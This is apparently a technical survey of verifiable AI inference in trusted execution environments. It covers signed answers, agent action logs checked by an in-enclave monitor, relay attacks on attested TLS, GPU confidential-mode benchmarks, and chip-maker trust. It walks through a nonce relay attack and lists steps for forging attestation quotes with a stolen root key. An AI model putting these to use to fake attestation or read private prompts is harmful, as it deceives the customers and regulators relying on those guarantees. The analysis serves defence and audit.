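The published pseudocode needs repair before anyone builds on it. According to the text, the audit attestation binds the model and the test to the score, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function. A literal implementation would leave the score unsigned, so an operator could publish any number beside a genuine attestation. Schnabl and colleagues also left protection against replayed attestations out of the published protocols, though they note that a real system would need it.

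Their prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which at the time restricted them to CPUs. They used Llama-3.1-8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each and sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which contains attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary CPU servers and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

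| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

On the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the ordinary server. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because it needed a larger machine, with extra cores for the host. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the ordinary CPU. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

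The accuracy figures give no sign that the enclave made the model worse. With 500 questions, chance can move a score by about four points either way, enough to explain the differences among the three CPU setups. The GPU's higher score probably reflects its less compressed model and other differences in configuration. The 7.5-point gap between the GPU and the enclave also shows the risk of auditing a compressed model but serving the original.

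### Signing more than one step

A single signature over a prompt and an answer is too simple for a system that uses several models. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a second model checks each answer for sensitive information and rewrites the answer if it finds any. The TEE signs the original answer, the verdict and the rewrite separately, and the later signatures include the first. Customers who receive a rewrite can therefore confirm that the approved rewriting model produced it from the signed answer.

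Agents need a longer record, because they may read websites, run programs and send emails before they finish. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, propose one for regulators who test AI systems before release. A planning model first lists the tool calls that the user's request should require. A monitor inside the TEE compares every action with the list and with the applicable law, blocks those that do not fit, and records both kinds. Each record *i* gets a hash *m*<sub>i</sub>, and the monitor adds it to a chain:

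$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, seq_i \,\|\, m_i)$$

The number *seq*<sub>i</sub> gives the action's position. If an agent reads product reviews, summarizes them and emails the summary, deleting the record of the email or moving it ahead of the record of the summary changes the final hash. When several agents work in parallel, a second hash covers how their records branch and rejoin. The monitor puts both hashes in one quote, which then covers the whole run. Without the quote, the chain would prove nothing, since anyone can invent a list of actions and compute a consistent chain for it.

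With a Merkle tree, a customer can check one answer without learning about anyone else's. In *KNOX*, the verifier needs the complete record, but can then detect a missing or reordered action. The verifier also compares hashes of the weights for the planner, the agent and the model that judges legal compliance, because an operator could replace any of the three.

### What a valid signature does not prove

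A signature cannot show that the measured code works correctly. If a bug lets one customer's text leak into another's prompt, or makes the program hash a different answer from the one it sends, the measurement still matches and the signature on the hash is still valid. Reproducible builds let auditors find out which code ran, but the auditors must still check that code for bugs.

The measurement and the signature may also both miss some of what affects an answer. For example, Duddu and colleagues restrict which operating system functions an agent in their system may use, and generate new restrictions for each prompt. The TDX quote covers the machine's state at launch, and the signed policy records which restrictions should apply, but the quote alone cannot show that the machine installed them. They suggest adding the installed restrictions to one of the runtime registers, but leave this to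 future work. GPU evidence can have a similar gap if nothing ties the GPU's report to the machine that signed the answer.

Input can also change before it reaches the TEE. In the design from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, software outside the TEE converts each grant proposal to a standard text format and removes hidden content. The record includes hashes of the original file and the converted text. An auditor can confirm that the model read the converted text, but has to repeat the conversion to check that the agency didn't remove a paragraph that would have raised the score.

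A signature also does not show that a model's decision is good. According to the grant paper, attestation can certify only that the right model and scoring rules processed an unaltered input. The same applies when one model checks another. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the checking model caught only 75% of the leaks in one of nine test settings, and its wrong verdicts would carry signatures as valid as those on its correct ones.

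A signature covers one answer and provides no evidence about the others. An operator could run the advertised model in a TEE for customers who check signatures and a cheaper model for everyone else. Logs and Merkle trees do not solve this, because a tree's root covers only the answers that the program put in the tree. Each customer therefore has to check their own signatures. How far a regulator could rely on signatures depends on whether the regulator can count the operator's machines.

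The operator can also choose among signed answers. Since it controls the traffic to the TEE, it can submit the same question and nonce 20 times and forward whichever answer it prefers. If the model samples at random, the answers may differ, and all will have valid signatures. The program could prevent this by deriving its random seed from the nonce, so that repeated runs give the same answer, but the inference software would have to be fully deterministic. Audits have the same weakness, because the operator can withhold a bad score and run the test again.

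### When the quote and the connection lead to different machines

A customer with a private prompt needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. Most connections use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and the server signs the exchange with a private key. Attested TLS adds a quote. In the intra-handshake variant, the server sends the quote during the handshake, and the quote's 64 free bytes are supposed to link it to that connection.

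This link is easy to get wrong. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early design for SGX, warned of relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents evidence that describes a different machine. The design put the linking information in the server's certificate so that existing TLS software would not need changes.

*Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference, reports tests of seven possible links using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed relay attacks, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards.

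| What the quote contains | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's system |
| A separate attestation nonce | |
| The early exporter, a value that TLS derives near the start of the handshake | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
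| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 06 of a draft standard for attested TLS |

The attack is simple when the quote contains only a nonce, as Sardar (2026) shows in slides for an IETF meeting. The customer connects to the attacker's machine and sends the nonce. The attacker forwards it to a genuine TEE, gets back a quote containing the nonce, and gives that quote to the customer. The quote passes every check, so the customer sends the prompt to the attacker.

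Including the server's public key in the quote makes this relay attack harder, because the attacker must then sign the handshake with the matching private key. If that key leaks, the attacker can still complete the handshake and fetch a quote from the genuine TEE as before. A nonce does not help, since the attacker can relay it too.

How serious this is depends on how likely the key is to leak. Sardar and colleagues point out that the key usually comes from ordinary software inside the virtual machine, so a bug, a mistake in distributing keys or poor random numbers could expose it. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Under the assumptions in *TEE Anchor* (2026), however, such a leak requires a physical attack. Those assumptions seem optimistic for an AI service, where a lot of inference software may share the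 virtual machine with the key.

Relay attacks threaten the secrecy of the prompt more than the integrity of a signed answer. An attacker in the middle can read the prompt and pass it on, but cannot change the prompt or the answer without invalidating the signature over their hashes. If the program signs answers with its TLS key, however, an attacker who steals that key can also forge them.

A related attack sends the customer to the wrong server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that two attested TLS protocols, one of them Intel's, replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The customer learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. Slides from FOSDEM (2026) describe how an attacker could divert the connection to a different data centre. *TEE Anchor* considers this a threat only if someone can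 physically attack the machine at the other end, which a dishonest operator could arrange.

The best documented case is Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware and rates the severity 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and names three other affected systems: Contrast, the consortium's proof of concept and Meta's Private Processing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Private Processing as a system for WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) notes in slides for an IETF hackathon that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design extensively, but without formal methods, and had missed the problem.

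The consortium archived its implementation in July 2026, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory the same month. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. They compared the severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and concluded that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score.

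Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation to after the handshake. The keys that encrypt the customer's data depend on the handshake messages. A quote sent during the handshake is part of those messages, so it cannot contain a value derived from the keys, but a quote sent afterward can. An attacker in the middle shares one set of secrets with the customer and another with the TEE, so a relayed quote would contain the wrong value. Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to this approach in September. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the *Identity Crisis* paper, Sardar says the team's own proposal for post-handshake attestation is still being formally analyzed.

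Cocos AI repaired its protocol differently. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that it now ties the evidence to the individual TLS session, which is the second of three levels defined by Sardar and colleagues. The third level, which covers the keys for the customer's data, may be impossible to achieve during the handshake. Cocos AI also published two critical advisories in August. One concerned its check for AMD machines, which could accept evidence with the linking field empty or missing, so even a sound link would have offered no protection.

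Other proposals avoid changing TLS. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the attestation to the state of the current connection at the receiving end and checks the server's identity separately. *Attestable Audits* has users encrypt each prompt to a key in the TEE's attestation, so someone who relays the message cannot read it without the decryption key. *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement showing which organisation a machine belongs to, which protects customers from impostors but not from the organisation itself.

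## How much slower is inference inside an enclave?

A language model in a well-configured TEE on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs loses about 1–3% of its throughput, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it produces per second. With unmodified serving software, the same hardware can lose 30–40%. Both figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the most detailed study of the question so far. The losses vary so much because protection barely slows the GPU's computation but does slow its exchanges with the CPU and other GPUs, and some programs make far more of these exchanges than others. Even the larger losses are small compared with the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs, which verify an answer without trusted hardware.

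### Where the time goes

Confidential computing mode is NVIDIA's name for the setting that turns on a GPU's TEE. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured how it affects speed on a B300, the larger of the two Blackwell data-center GPUs. Large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 0.1% longer. According to Yin and Wang, the GPU protects its own memory by controlling access to it rather than encrypting every byte, so work on data already there runs at nearly full speed.

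Copying data between the CPU and the GPU is much slower inside an enclave. On the B300, encrypting the data and passing it through shared memory reduced the speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200, and extra CPU threads did not help because only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Yin and Wang reached up to 34 gigabytes per second by dividing the copying among several processes.

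Programs normally hide the time a copy takes by giving the GPU other work during the copy. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait until the copy finishes, even if the program is written not to wait. For a chatbot, this wait matters more than the lower copying speed because its copies are tiny but happen at every step.

Sending commands to the GPU is slower too. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, such as one matrix multiplication, and the CPU has to submit each of them. In confidential mode, the CPU sends these commands over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took practically the same time in both modes.

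The last slowdown occurs when a model is too large for one GPU and is split across several. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. On four B200s, encryption reduced the bandwidth for direct copies by 11–18% and lengthened a small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for the operation that adds up partial results from all the GPUs, but the speeds in their table (185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it) work out to a loss of 16%.

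### One decoding step

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through all its layers, called a decoding step. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates such a step with GPU commands alone, so that no serving software could confuse the result. It has 36 layers, handles eight requests together and submits about 181 kernels per step. At 12 microseconds each, confidential mode should add:

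$$181 \times 12\ \mu\mathrm{s} = 2172\ \mu\mathrm{s} \approx 2.2\ \mathrm{ms}$$

They then timed the step on one B200, first submitting every kernel separately and then submitting the whole step at once:

| Submission | Unprotected | Confidential | Added time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs | 2.41 times |
| Whole step at once | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs | 1.04 times |

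With separate submissions, the added time was 3.7 milliseconds, and the calculation accounts for less than 60% of it. To account for all of it, each submission would have had to add about 20 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid do not explain the difference. They advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum because a submission took about 31 microseconds when eight GPUs shared one protected partition, but the test program used a single GPU. The program's step also copies a result back to the CPU, but the wait for that copy was only about 5 microseconds in a smaller version of the test.

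CUDA graphs reduce this slowdown, as the second row of the table shows. A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of kernels that the CPU can submit as a unit. Once the program has recorded the step, the CPU makes one submission instead of 181. The GPU does the same arithmetic, but the CPU sends almost nothing over the encrypted channel, so the slowdown falls from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Real serving software does not get all of this benefit. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, breaks its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time, its throughput fell by 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. This increase of 2.28 milliseconds is close to the 2.22 expected from 185 submissions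 at 12 microseconds each. The added time per step is fixed, so it matters less when a server handles more requests together. Asad and Grunseid project a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service, but they did not measure it.

Yin and Wang attribute vLLM's slowdown to copies, whereas the other team attributes it to submissions. They profiled vLLM on a B300 with a 27-billion-parameter model, where confidential mode reduced throughput by 26%. Each of 1,138 small copies to the GPU took about 1.36 milliseconds longer than usual, which accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The two teams used different GPUs, models and vLLM versions, which may partly explain the disagreement. NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks, so both teams had to infer much of what happens from CPU-side timings.

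### The B200 study

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs both times. They changed only the GPU's confidential setting and whether the virtual machine ran under Intel TDX. This rules out differences between machines, which can easily exceed a 2% effect. They also rebooted between runs because leftovers from an earlier program had made a 2% loss look like 16%.

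| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, 120-billion-parameter model that cannot overlap steps | 1.7–2.8% |
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and software | 2.8–3.6% |

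The software in all five rows is SGLang, another open-source server. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 simultaneous requests to the 8-billion-parameter model, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The main patch moves this wait to a separate CPU thread so that the main thread can keep sending work to the GPU. The 120-billion-parameter model can't start a step without the result of the previous one, so it doesn't have this overlap even in normal mode, and its throughput loss was small even without the patch.

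The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the patched test used a much larger model than the unpatched test. Larger models tend to lose less speed even without the patch, since the GPU spends more of each step computing. Asad and Grunseid mention a better comparison, in which the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The patch evidently works, but the evidence for a loss under 1% covers only the 72-billion-parameter model. The patch was also not yet standard in the released versions of the serving programs.

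When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them causes some slowdown that better software cannot remove. The 229-billion-parameter model, MiniMax-M2.7, uses only about 6 billion of its parameters for each token. It lost half as much speed on four GPUs as on eight, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results for each layer, and it still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Using more GPUs than the model needs therefore adds encryption overhead for little gain in speed.

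These losses apply to prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. When Asad and Grunseid cut the answers to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. The GPUs must exchange results for the entire prompt before the model produces its first token, and a short answer spreads that delay over fewer tokens. A service that reads long documents and replies "approve" or "reject" will therefore probably lose more than 3%. Single runs also varied with the same settings (eight GPUs, 32 simultaneous requests, 2,048-token answers), giving a loss of 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another. Only the 1.5% and 2.8–3.6% figures, which are based on five runs in each mode, deserve much weight.

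How an operator divides the model among GPUs also matters. With MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers split between GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With each request's attention kept on a single GPU, the loss for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts lengthened. The two tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs, though Asad and Grunseid present the comparison as a test of the division alone.

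An enclave slows training more than inference because training keeps the links constantly busy. On eight GPUs, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 (13% longer), and a step for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid summarize the slowdown as 10–13%, but that range leaves out their test with 8-bit arithmetic, where the first model's steps took 24% longer.

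Confidential mode did not increase power consumption, and it reserved 700 megabytes of memory on a GPU with 183 gigabytes available. The study did not measure attestation or the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also report unfavorable results.

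### NVIDIA's 98%

At the top of its own post on the subject, NVIDIA advertises security at 98% of unprotected performance. The table further down gives the throughput losses for the same 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s, with answers of 1,024 tokens:

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
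| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. The average loss was 3.9%, so 96% would have been a fairer headline figure. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, where several other studies found the largest penalty, but the table omits it. NVIDIA sells the GPUs and used SGLang with patches for confidential mode, so the table shows what a well-prepared operator can achieve.

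Without that preparation, vLLM on a heavily loaded B300 lost 13–14% with ordinary models and 25–28% with mixture-of-experts models in Yin and Wang's tests. At a fixed rate of about 1.2 requests per second, the loss was only 1.1% because the machine had time to spare. An operator with idle capacity may hardly notice confidential mode, but one that runs its GPUs at full load has to buy more of them.

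Turning off one vLLM feature recovered 57% of the lost throughput, which rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 without protection. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. Confidential mode prevents this overlap, but vLLM still incurs the overhead of attempting it. Most of the remaining loss came from giving up the feature, since an unprotected server with the same setting reached only 4,153. Yin and Wang work at Phala, another confidential computing company, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs, which are reliable enough to measure a 25% loss but not a 1% loss.

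They also found that faster GPUs lose a larger share of their speed. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell GPU, and 26% on the B300. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner, but the delay in communicating with the CPU stays about the same, so it takes up a larger share of each step. The two machines ran different versions of vLLM, so some of the difference may come from the software.

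### Older GPUs

The first widely available confidential GPUs were NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and an early benchmark gave them a reputation for almost no slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a loss below 7% for most queries. On an H100, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.9% of its tokens per second, a 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.6%, and a 70-billion-parameter model had no measurable loss. But the largest model, compressed to fit on one GPU, produced only 2.5 tokens per second. At that speed each token takes 400 milliseconds, so an added delay of a few milliseconds is hard to detect, and the result is little evidence of how a large model would perform at normal speed. Most of the paper's authors worked at Phala, and another worked at io.net, which helped fund the study.

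Later tests on Hopper GPUs gave conflicting results. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found performance losses of 4.4–7.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford found average losses of 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one, but the losses grew sharply with 32 or more requests at a time.

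Two studies from 2026 found larger slowdowns. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, rented an H100 from Google Cloud. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 15% of its throughput and a 30-billion-parameter model lost 17%. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The first token arrived 22–28% later. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so an operator that tests only at low load may buy too little capacity. The paper recommends reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

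Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200. The time between tokens was 35% to 74% longer inside an enclave than in an ordinary virtual machine, with the smallest increases in the largest batches. Their own security software added no measurable delay. Some of them work at Scontain, which is connected with that software, or at the cloud company STACKIT.

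Neither study from 2026 traced its delays to particular operations, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the serving software. The tests with small models suggest that an operator has to measure the slowdown with its own model, software and traffic rather than rely on a percentage from someone else's benchmark.

### When the model does not stay on the GPU

All of these tests loaded a model once and left it in place. An operator that offers many rarely used models may have to swap them in and out, and every swap sends gigabytes through the slow encrypted path. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that took turns on one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server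 completed about half of its requests in time with confidential mode and 70% without it.

Inference ran at the same rate in both modes, and the whole difference came from loading. Even the unprotected GPU spent less than half its time producing answers. The researchers, from the University of Murcia and IBM, chose relaxed deadlines for work such as invoice processing, where a company might share a GPU between models to save money. If the server also signs its answers, it has to hash a model's weights again after each swap, unless it keeps an already hashed copy in protected memory.

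The slowdown is even greater if a model is too large for the GPU and parts of it have to be moved there at every step. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports tests in which confidential mode cut performance by 83–88% when the software kept weights in CPU memory and sent them over as needed, and by 33–53% when it moved the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model saves for each conversation. The PipeLLM system reduces these losses by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it early, but it cannot restore the full copying speed.

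Yin and Wang found that restoring a saved conversation on the B300 increased the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The vLLM setting that helped with ordinary answers reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

### Running the model on a CPU

A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors with SGX, with TDX and with neither. On a single processor, SGX added about 5–6% overhead and TDX about 6–11%. TDX runs inside a virtual machine, which added 2–5% even without the security features, and memory encryption caused much of the rest. These chips do not guarantee freshness, so someone who can tamper with the memory modules could replace current data with an older copy. Guaranteeing freshness would slow inference further.

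Both technologies did worse when the model needed two processors. TDX lost 12–24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The processors encrypt data sent between them, and neither technology reliably placed data in the memory nearest the processor using it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was too large for one processor's memory and missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token.

CPUs can still be cheaper for light use. At cloud prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX when handling few requests at once, but the CPU's advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, by contrast, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as a GPU. That prototype used four processor cores, whereas Chrapek and colleagues used up to a full server processor with special circuits for matrix arithmetic and compared it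 with a more expensive GPU. Intel supplied hardware and financial support for their study.

### Starting up and signing answers

Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX machine and its H200 together, which happens once, at startup, and another 0.015 seconds to attest the application. Their verifier ran on the same server with Intel's certificates already stored, and it skipped some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model. Attestation takes longer over the internet. In the Stanford prototype, using Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services for it added 2–6 seconds to the start of each chat.

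A TEE without a GPU can be much quicker to check. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that runs in an AWS Nitro enclave and forwards prompts to a commercial model. In 95% of measurements, verifying the enclave's attestation took at most 4.8 milliseconds, and setting up the encrypted session took at most 4.0. These figures exclude the time to produce the attestation.

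Loading and hashing the weights can take far longer than attestation. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential mode. Both times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown they report measures the difference between the loaders, not the slowdown from protection. At the speed reported in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hashing this 59-gigabyte model for signed answers would add about four minutes, far longer than loading it with the faster loader.

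Signing an answer takes less than a millisecond. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed receipts for the tokens a customer pays for. Signing one took 0.53 milliseconds with an ordinary software key and 0.76 milliseconds with a key isolated in a TEE. These measurements come from a laptop, so a server's times will differ, but the signatures in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* took about as long. The slower time is about 0.02% of the 3.3 seconds that requests through the AWS gateway typically took.

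An operator that already uses confidential mode to protect its customers' prompts could therefore add signatures with almost no further slowdown. An operator that wants only the signatures still has to run the whole model in a TEE, so its inference slows by however much confidential mode slows its particular hardware and software.

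## What must be believed about the chip maker?

A verifier can check the mathematics of a quote, but it can't check how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA built the chip, stored its keys or wrote its firmware. Anyone who accepts a signed answer therefore relies on several assumptions about the company, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| The verifier must believe that | If this is false |
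|---|---|
| The maker kept no copies of the secrets in its chips | Anyone with a copy can sign quotes in a chip's name |
| The maker certifies only keys that are inside real chips | A key on a laptop can pass for a chip |
| Nobody else has the maker's firmware-signing keys | A thief can load firmware that reads protected memory or signs false quotes |
| Closed firmware does what the maker's documents describe | A bug or hidden function can defeat the protection on every chip that runs it |
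| The maker's verification service and revocation lists are honest | Verifiers keep accepting keys that the maker knows are compromised |
| No government forces the maker to cheat | Any of these failures can happen in secret, perhaps for a single target |

### Copies of the secrets

Intel burns a random Root Sealing Key into the fuses of each processor with SGX. Intel says in a support article that it then removes all traces of the key from its systems. It wrote the article for customers who cannot verify this claim, but the article gives them no way to verify it.

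The chips have another burned-in secret, the Root Provisioning Key. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older documents described Intel keeping a copy of each chip's key in a hardware security module (a device built to protect keys) in a guarded data centre. Intel no longer publishes documentation on this key. These root keys matter because the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies a server's attestation key, is derived from them.

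In servers with several processors, the processors instead agree on new random platform keys and encrypt them for Intel's registration service. According to Intel, the service uses these keys to generate the public half of the PCK. Software computes the public half of such a key from the private half, so the service must be able to work out the private half, at least briefly.

Operators can choose whether Intel then stores the encrypted platform keys or holds them only long enough to issue the certificate. The certificate's Cached Keys flag records the choice. A verifier could accept only certificates for which Intel did not store the keys, but it would have to trust Intel to set the flag accurately. The encrypted keys also pass through the operator's systems on their way to Intel. If Intel's decryption key leaked, a dishonest operator that had saved the encrypted keys could calculate its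 own server's PCK and use it to certify false attestation keys.

AMD deliberately keeps the seeds for the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Keys (VLEKs) that it supplies to cloud providers, so it can calculate any VLEK. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), each combination of provider and product line has its own seed, and the certificate names the provider. A verifier can avoid relying on VLEKs by accepting only the key derived from the chip's own secret. But AMD's server issues certificates for that key on request, for whichever firmware version the chip is running. This suggests that AMD keeps either the chips' secrets or a long list of public keys calculated from them in advance.

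NVIDIA says that no software or firmware can access a GPU's identity key. That assurance covers the GPU once it is in use, but not the factory that burned the key into it.

### A certificate for a chip that does not exist

A maker, or a thief with its root key, can forge quotes without a copy of any chip's secrets, and without a chip. The forger could proceed as follows:

1. Generate an ordinary key pair on a laptop.
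2. Use the root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, and use that to certify the laptop's public key as the key of a chip with up-to-date firmware.
3. When a verifier sends a nonce, write a quote that contains the nonce, the published measurement of the approved software and the hash of an answer-signing key, which is also on the laptop.
4. Sign the quote, then sign any combination of model, prompt and answer.

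The forged quote passes every check. The nonce matches, and the signatures lead to the root key that the verifier already trusts. No revocation list includes the certificate, because only the forger knows that it is false. The forger also chooses the firmware version, debug setting and measurement that the quote reports.

The verifier can't detect the fraud because a signature depends only on the message, the private key and sometimes a random number, not on whether the key is stored in a chip or a file. The verifier's only evidence that the key was in a chip was the certificate, which the forger wrote.

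Intel checks the processors in a new multi-processor server before registering it. Its registration service has a database with a certificate for each processor that may register, and it rejects the server if any of the processors is missing from the database or revoked. A rejected server can still run enclaves but cannot attest to them. This check stops an operator from registering a fake processor, but it does not stop someone who has the root key and never contacts the service.

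AMD's records might not help to expose a false certificate. Its server generates each VLEK certificate on request and does not store it, so AMD has no collection of genuine certificates to compare with a suspicious one. However, each AMD product line has its own root key, so the theft of one key would affect only one generation of chips.

### Signed firmware and revocation lists

A chip runs firmware signed by its maker, so the signing keys are as sensitive as the root key. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) lists any AMD-signed firmware among the things an SEV-SNP customer must trust. A thief with AMD's firmware-signing key could put new firmware on the secure processor and control the memory encryption keys and the attestation reports. Only Intel-signed enclaves can use the PCK, so a thief with Intel's enclave-signing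 key could write an enclave that makes a genuine chip certify a false attestation key.

The chip must also check the signatures properly. Google researchers reported a flaw in AMD chips that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and remove the protection from a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The flaw became public in February 2025, and AMD has fixed it. The security blog Unmitigated Risk attributes it to an insecure hash function in the signature check. An attacker could have exploited the flaw without stealing a key from AMD.

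Even a verifier that does all the cryptographic checks itself depends on the maker to learn which keys are no longer safe. A maker that discovers that a key was stolen has a commercial reason to delay revoking it, because revocation may cut off customers who did nothing wrong. In a 2022 case that Unmitigated Risk lists, vulnerable SGX platforms still had trusted status months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

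The certificate format can also hinder revocation. AMD gives every VLEK certificate the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so they could not revoke one VLEK certificate without revoking all the others from the same issuer.

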